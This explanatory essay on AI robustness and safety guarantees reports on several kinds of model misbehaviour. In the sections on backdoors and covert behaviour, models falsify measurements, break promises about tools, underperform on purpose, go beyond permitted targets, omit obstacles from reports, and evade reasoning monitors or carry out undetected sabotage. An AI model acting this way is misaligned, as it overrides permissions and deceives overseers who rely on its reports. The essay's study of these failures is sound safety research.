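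Adversarial training searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour, but the search may find only near misses, such as inputs that resemble the trigger. The model can then reduce its training loss equally well by giving up the bad behaviour or by misbehaving only when the exact trigger appears. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, some models did become better at recognising their triggers, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it and made the models look safer in tests.

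A more selective trigger is also harder to find, because inputs that nearly match it no longer set off the behaviour and so can't guide a later search. Gradient masking similarly hindered attacks on image classifiers by hiding the gradients that guided them.

The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour once a model has it. The researchers put the behaviour there themselves, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such behaviour.

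### Training against covert behaviour

Language models sometimes act covertly even when nobody has planted a backdoor, for instance by misreporting what they have done. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the model sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately did badly in tests to avoid losing abilities. GPT-5 did these things less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

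In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo reported an attempt to train this behaviour away. They wanted models to follow safety principles instead of learning to avoid detection, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. On tests unlike the training examples, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini, a reduction of about thirtyfold that few interventions in this field have matched.

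Some serious failures remained. At a rate of 0.4%, a model would have about a 98% chance of acting covertly at least once in 1,000 independent tasks. The rate in ordinary work is probably much lower, because researchers design the tests to tempt a model into misbehaving, but companies give their models far more than 1,000 tasks.

The larger difficulty is that the models also became more likely to notice that somebody was testing them. Let q be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose it always behaves well in those. If it acts covertly at rate r when it doesn't recognise a test, the measured rate is

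m = (1 − q) × r.

With q = 0 and r = 13%, m is 13%. If training halved r without changing q, m would fall to 6.5%. If it instead raised q to 97% without changing r, m would fall to 0.39%, almost exactly the reported figure. That is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that recognition explains the whole reduction. A smaller rise in q would still explain part of it, but the measured rate alone isn't enough to determine how much.

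Researchers can try to estimate q by reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. The OpenAI and Apollo study relied heavily on such reasoning, and Digital Watch reports that the teams warned against training methods that would make that reasoning less transparent. But a model can recognise a test without writing this down, which makes the estimate of q too low. In later work on the same problem, OpenAI acknowledged that awareness of being tested had already influenced alignment evaluation results.

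### Alignment tests in late 2026

OpenAI's next generation of models did better on many tests of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks. OpenAI also built a new test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the targets it has permission to touch. OpenAI reports that, without their usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

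The fall from 48% to zero is a real change in behaviour on that test. But a measured rate of zero, like FAR.AI's for universal jailbreaks, only sets an upper limit on the true failure rate, and only for situations like those tested.

OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The news site Transformer describes a test in which researchers told models to answer one question while writing their reasoning about something else, and only Astra managed it. According to Transformer, OpenAI concluded that this kind of control makes written reasoning a less trustworthy way to tell whether a model is aligned.

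In November, OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main findings from their system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests. Both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

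Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the underlying problem to become harder as models improve. The scores can't confirm his judgement about this trend, but his argument explains why the same score is weaker evidence from a more test-aware model than from its predecessor. In the formula above, a higher q with the same m implies a higher r.

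The releases also show that a gain in one model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, it found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined in the GPT-6.2 models, and it compensated by adjusting what they refuse. Developers have to test each new model because further training can undo earlier gains.

### Whether anyone was searching for failures

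The low failure rates in these studies come from different kinds of test. Setting them beside the results of a targeted search, where one exists, shows how much the kind of test matters:

| Behaviour | Result without a targeted search | Result of a targeted search |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping injuries out of stories | 2 misses in 2,447 | A failure every 26 minutes with the tool |
| Winning at Go | Better than any human player | At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo lost 97.3% of games |
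| Avoiding covert actions (o3) | 0.4% after training | No comparable figure |
| Staying within permitted targets (GPT-6 Astra) | 0% | No comparable figure |

The searchers in the first two rows had advantages that are hard to reproduce for the other two. A Go attacker plays thousands of games, each of which ends in a clear win or loss. Redwood's contractors saw the classifier's score change with every word they replaced. Someone searching for covert behaviour has to invent a believable situation, let the model work through it and establish whether the model hid anything. If the model detects that the situation is artificial, the attempt may fail without showing how the model would behave in a real one.

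OpenAI's tests of its own monitors came closer to a search, because the company instructed its models to evade them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and that it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. The company found no sign that the model could hide complicated reasoning in ordinary text, so this kind of evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These results measure what Astra can do when told to. OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol when nobody asks it to.

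## How far the record extends to other properties

Most developers would rather have guarantees about honesty and catastrophic harm than about small photographs. The record on robustness bears on those properties through an argument from an easier case to harder ones:

1. Robustness to small changes is unusually well defined and cheap to test.
2. Years of work have not guaranteed it, even for standard tasks.
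3. Properties such as honesty, or never helping to cause a catastrophe, are harder to define and test.
4. Nobody should therefore expect similar effort to guarantee them.

The conclusion depends on the premises and on two further assumptions, that researchers gave the easier case a fair try and that future researchers will have much the same tools. The premises and both assumptions are open to dispute.

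### How easy the easy case was

A researcher can test an image classifier's robustness with an attack program, some labelled pictures and computing time. An altered picture keeps the label of the original, so no person has to judge the answer. Testing honesty requires someone to establish what was true and what the model had reason to believe, and researchers cannot test for catastrophic harm by letting it happen.

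The definition of adversarial examples used for images has flaws. An attack within the usual limit on changes to the image can alter some small photographs so much that the original label no longer fits. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, objected that under such a definition every model with boundaries between categories has adversarial examples. He also thought the limit on the attacker was unnatural and the definition wrongly treated all errors as equally serious.

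For malicious software, Evans used a definition of adversarial examples with no measure of distance. An altered file counts if the detector classifies it as harmless and it still behaves maliciously. A program can check the behaviour by opening the file in an isolated virtual machine. In an experiment on 500 malicious PDF files, one simple edit turned 162 into adversarial examples. A property can therefore be easy to test without a perturbation budget, as long as a program can detect the harm.

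Easy testing also helps attackers. Researchers can use gradients to test an image defence in minutes, and attackers can use them to break it just as quickly. Automated searches over text work much less well. A property that is hard to test might therefore fail less often in practice than image robustness does, though nobody could show this. The argument concerns what developers can guarantee and leaves open how often systems will fail.

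### The size and quality of the effort

Nicholas Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The university's automatic continuation of the list had added 2,806 by September 1, 2026, for a total of about 16,500. That total overstates the amount of work on robust classifiers, because a learned filter selects the newer papers, and those from August 2026 include attacks on robots, speech models and malware detectors.

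If the average paper took half a person-year, the whole list represents about 8,000 person-years. If only a tenth of that went into defences, defences still received about 800 person-years. Both fractions are guesses, but the effort was clearly large.

Public spending is easier to trace for individual programmes than for the whole field. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched the programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The agency described the field as "increasingly pessimistic" about defences (quoted in Route Fifty, *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense*, 2019). DARPA (2019) wanted a new generation of defences because existing ones protected against only the specific attacks their designers had chosen in advance.

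A University of Maryland project received a $3.1 million GARD award, partly to prove that certain attacks could not succeed, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. Intel and Georgia Tech led another team for four years. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the programme was ending. A DARPA official said that the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and open-source tools, but did not claim a guarantee. These sums are small compared with the more than $2 billion that DARPA's AI Next campaign had invested since 2018, so a critic could fairly say that governments never made robustness a priority.

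Much of the effort also went into defences that their designers had tested badly. According to GARD's budget documents, existing defences were brittle because of weak testing and a focus on individual attacks. In his 2019 keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini reviewed the defences from six leading conferences held between 2016 and 2018. He marked those from four conferences as broken and those from the other two as mostly or partly broken. He called many of the original tests "cargo cult evaluations", meaning that they only went through the motions of an attack.

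Carlini (2020) wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that he and three colleagues had spent two months breaking the thirteen defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study. Even if all four worked full time, that is less than three person-weeks per defence. The designers could have done the same work, but a new method with a high score is publishable, and a designer who breaks the method before submitting it may have nothing to publish. A failed academic defence also rarely costs its designers money, whereas a failed product might.

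This waste explains the field's many false successes better than it explains the errors that remain in well-tested work. Researchers have tested adversarial training against strong attacks since 2017, and a public ranking later rewarded real improvements, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still took seven years to rise from 44% to 75%. In his keynote, Carlini contrasted the field's six years of work since 2013 with the much more impressive progress in generating images between 2014 and 2017. Both fields used neural networks and similar hardware, so a general lack of talent or computing power probably doesn't explain the gap. One difference is that an attacker judges a classifier by its worst answers, while people usually judge an image generator by its typical pictures.

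The second premise therefore survives, with a qualification: researchers have certificates for some inputs, but no guarantee for the whole task.

### What made proofs possible in cryptography

Other fields guarantee behaviour against intelligent attackers. In a 2018 comparison, Evans wrote that proofs were required in cryptography and common in system security, but for adversarial machine learning he wrote only "making progress?"

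The one-time pad, a simple cipher, shows how short such a proof can be. The sender and receiver share a random key k with as many bits as the message m. The sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1, which gives the coded text c. For any message of n bits and any coded text of the same length, exactly one of the 2ⁿ keys turns the first into the second, so

P(c | m) = 1/2ⁿ.

The probability of getting the ciphertext c is the same for all messages of the same length. An eavesdropper who sees c therefore learns nothing about the message m except its length, however much computing power they have. The proof is easy because the designer chose both the operation and the way of picking keys, whereas nobody chooses what photographs of cats look like.

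Practical ciphers use shorter keys and rely on the attacker having limited computing power. Trying all 2¹²⁸ possible 128-bit keys at 10¹⁸ per second would take about ten trillion years. Ten more bits would make that search 1,024 times longer while adding almost no computation for the user. In image robustness, by contrast, the defender would need several hundred times as much computation to gain about five percentage points, according to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula.

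The security of practical ciphers usually depends on unproved assumptions that no shortcut exists for breaking them, so cryptographers invite public attacks before they trust a design. MeriTalk reports that GARD's manager held up this openness as a model, saying that technology improves when people can "take a run at things". Robustness researchers have followed that example by publishing code and rankings, which has exposed many false claims. But openness can't give them the advantage cryptographers get from a longer key, which makes a cipher much harder to break for little extra computation.

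### What made proofs possible in software

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine). Its developers finished the first proof in 2009. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* lists 8,700 lines of C code, 200,000 lines of proof and about 25 person-years of work, including new research and tools. The developers found 160 bugs in the C code. Testing and student projects had caught only 16 of them before the verification of that code began in earnest.

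Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put the cost of the seL4 kernel at $362 per line of code, or roughly $3 million in all, about as much as GARD's Maryland award. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took 20.5, including 9 spent on general tools. They expected a second kernel of this kind to take only 8 person-years in total. Even the lower guess for image defences, 800 person-years, is about 30 times the effort behind seL4, so the amount of work can't explain the difference in their results.

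The seL4 team could write down exactly what the kernel should do, which took about four person-months. They also designed the kernel for verification, and when a proof failed, they could find the faulty step and change the code. A neural network's weights, by contrast, come from a training program, and no individual weight has a stated purpose. Robustness to small input changes also has an exact specification, but that hasn't been enough to guarantee it in practice, because networks that are easy to verify have so far been much less accurate.

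Even seL4's guarantee depends on the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code being correct. Changes also take a lot of work. Donaldson (2026) notes in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that checking the kernel again after adding one feature took about a person-year.

AI is now greatly reducing the human effort such proofs require. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* describes one of several attempts to automate proof work on seL4, which had remained "largely human-driven". *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes another, in which an AI system completed expert proofs, starting either from part of the proof or from nothing, and saved an average of 71.1% of the human effort.

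In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel that was not designed for verification. The two researchers took 102 days to verify its 6,657 lines, including the time to build their method, and found 11 bugs. The agents wrote most of the proof, which is about 1.6 million lines long, and a separate program checked it. People still planned the proof and decided what to prove, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

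One result of this work is a theorem about what appears on the screen. If a user types the command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed errors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anything will appear, and the project did not prove that programs can't read each other's data. A proof checker would not have caught either omission because, as Donaldson points out, it can't detect that somebody has specified the wrong thing.

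Donaldson and colleagues plan to verify the software that runs language models, which has an unusually clean specification. A known mathematical function gives the model's next token from its weights and the preceding text, and the software should compute that function. A proof that it does would rule out many security flaws and calculation errors, but the software would still reproduce every falsehood the weights give rise to.

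### Whether other properties are harder

The history of "unlearning" is a good test of the third premise because the goal changed from exact to vague. Researchers first wanted to remove the influence of a single training example, so that the model would be indistinguishable from one that had never seen it. Rando and colleagues note that this problem has exact solutions. With language models, developers want to remove whole subjects, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons. Nobody can say exactly which training examples contain that knowledge, and a model that fails to produce it in a test may still have it.

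Some researchers argue that a prohibition should be easier to satisfy than a demand for correct answers, because a safe model only has to avoid forbidden outputs, whereas a classifier has to label every picture correctly. A model can avoid all forbidden outputs by refusing every request, but if it also has to be useful, something must distinguish forbidden outputs from permitted ones while an attacker tries to disguise them. If anyone can download the model's weights, the attacker can also retrain it, which makes the task harder than resisting altered inputs alone.

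The objection is right when ordinary software can recognise what is forbidden. A Go program doesn't play illegal moves, because ordinary code removes them from its options, even if it loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat. A bank can similarly block transfers above a limit. No such check exists for whether an output is misleading or useful to a terrorist.

Others doubt that tiny changes to images have much to do with real dangers. Carlini (2021) urged researchers to work on real systems, such as malware detectors, that face realistic attackers and for which limits on pixel changes are irrelevant. In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, Catherine Olsson (catherio, 2019) agreed that people often justify the research too literally. But Olsson thought adversarial examples still disprove one kind of guarantee, since a system is unsafe if its safety depends on its classifier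 never making an obvious mistake.

The argument from robustness works even if small changes to an image aren't a realistic threat, provided they are an easier problem than the realistic ones. That is plausible when the harder problem includes the easier one, as when an attacker may make any change to an image, including a small one. The link to honesty is looser, since a model could be honest in every conversation and still mislabel altered photographs. A reader who commented on *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* saw little connection beyond the general deficiencies of machine learning. Those deficiencies do connect the two, because developers also train honesty by rewarding good results on examples. But this supports an analogy rather than a deduction, and the analogy is weaker for a system that is made honest in some other way.

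### Ordinary use and human error

Many systems face no attacker. KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups of stones, for example, did its users little harm until researchers searched for flaws. For such systems, a low average failure rate is the right goal, and ordinary training has been very good at achieving it.

A search for failures doesn't need a malicious person. Training rewards whatever scores well, so it can produce answers that merely look good to the program or person scoring them. An agent that keeps trying after software blocks it may find a way around. Besides asking whether an enemy exists, developers therefore have to ask whether anything in or around the system gains from a failure and can try repeatedly.

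People make comparable mistakes, and society manages without guarantees of how they will behave. Evans cited the Trojan horse as an ancient adversarial example, which the Trojans mistook for a gift.

Institutions limit the damage from human error with second signatures, spending limits and separate duties, and they can do the same for AI. But a second copy of the same model is a much poorer check than a second person, because a trick that deceives one bank clerk may fail on the next, while a trick that works on one model is likely to work on other copies with the same weights.

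### One failure in a million

Suppose a system fails once in a million actions and performs a billion actions a day. The expected number of failures is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000 a day.

A thousand failures a day is an excellent record if each is a clumsy translation or an unnecessary refusal. If each sends £50 to the wrong person, the losses come to £50,000 a day, which a large company could refund. This many failures are acceptable when each does little damage, somebody notices it, and the victim can recover.

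The failures also have to be reasonably independent. If an attacker publishes a method that works every time, an average of 1,000 failures a day could mean none for most of a year and then several hundred thousand in one afternoon, and the company might have no time to respond.

If one failure could start a pandemic, one is too many. Over ten years, the system would perform about 3.65 × 10¹² actions. To keep the chance of any catastrophe in that time below 1%, the failure rate p would have to satisfy

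p < 0.01 / (3.65 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Testing can't establish a rate this low. To show it with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3/p, or 10¹⁵, random trials without a failure. At a billion trials a day, that would take nearly 3,000 years.

The developer would need far fewer trials if most actions couldn't cause a catastrophe. Suppose software limits the dangerous abilities, so that only one action in a million could cause one. The system would then have 1,000 dangerous opportunities a day, and p could be a million times higher for the same overall risk. The developer would need about 1.1 billion trials, which would take little more than a day at the same speed. Those trials would have to resemble the real opportunities, and they would provide little evidence about the risk from an attacker who chooses the input. But reducing the number of chances to fail can help far more than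 any improvement in reliability that training has so far achieved.

### Whether AI will change the rate of progress

AI systems have now proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, so the speed of past research may be a poor guide to future progress. Relying on it assumes that future researchers will have similar tools, which already looks doubtful for software verification. The two people who verified xv6 with AI agents could hardly have written 1.6 million lines of proof by hand in 102 days.

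Image robustness could benefit too. It is exactly defined and can be scored automatically, so AI researchers could try thousands of training methods, and no theorem rules out a much better method for photographs. But Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes what automatic verification can do when the number of cases to check grows exponentially, as it does in exact verification of neural networks. AI is better at finding clever arguments that avoid checking every case, and an ordinary network may lack the structure such an argument needs. Training a different kind of network might work better.

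Honesty and harmlessness lack definitions that everyone can rely on. AI should help by proposing definitions and looking for cases where they fail. But if researchers have AI optimise an imperfect score for honesty, it may find the score's errors before it finds honest behaviour. Better AI also makes better attackers, such as the agents that learned to break published image defences. Faster research has the fewest obstacles in image robustness, so progress there would be an early sign that the past record is no longer a good guide.

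### Sorting properties by three questions

The record gives different predictions for different properties, depending on whether the property has a formal specification, whether something searches for failures, and whether people can tolerate a single failure:

| Property | Formal specification? | Does something search for failures? | Is one failure tolerable? | What the record predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
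| An operating-system kernel follows its specification | Yes | Yes | Often not | A proof, at a falling cost |
| An agent never pays an account named in untrusted text | Yes | Yes | Often not | A guarantee from software around the model |
| An image keeps its label under small changes | Yes, with flaws | Yes | Depends on the use | Proofs for some images and slow gains on the rest |
| Translations are accurate in everyday use | No | Rarely | Usually | A low failure rate, which testing can measure |
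| A model never helps to build weapons | No | Yes | Not for the worst weapons | Higher costs for attackers, but no guarantee |
| A model reports honestly on its own work | Only in part | Sometimes | Depends on the report | Large average gains and an unknown worst case |
| An AI system never causes a catastrophe | No | Possibly | No | No guarantee from training and testing |

A formal specification makes a proof possible in principle, but the image row shows that it isn't sufficient. The kernel and the payment rule have both a specification and an enforcing program that people can design for verification. Without a specification, the second question matters most. Random tests give a fair estimate of how often failures will happen if nothing searches for them, but can be badly misleading if something does. In that case, the answer to the third question determines whether anyone should use the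 system without further protection.

The answers can change with the setting. Accurate translation becomes a different problem when somebody writes a document to deceive the translator, or when the text is a warning between two armies. Developers can also change the answers by narrowing a property. "The model reports honestly on its own work" has no complete specification, but "the model never reports that a test passed when the log records a failure" is close to one. A program can compare each such report with the log and block the false ones, if the model can't edit the log.
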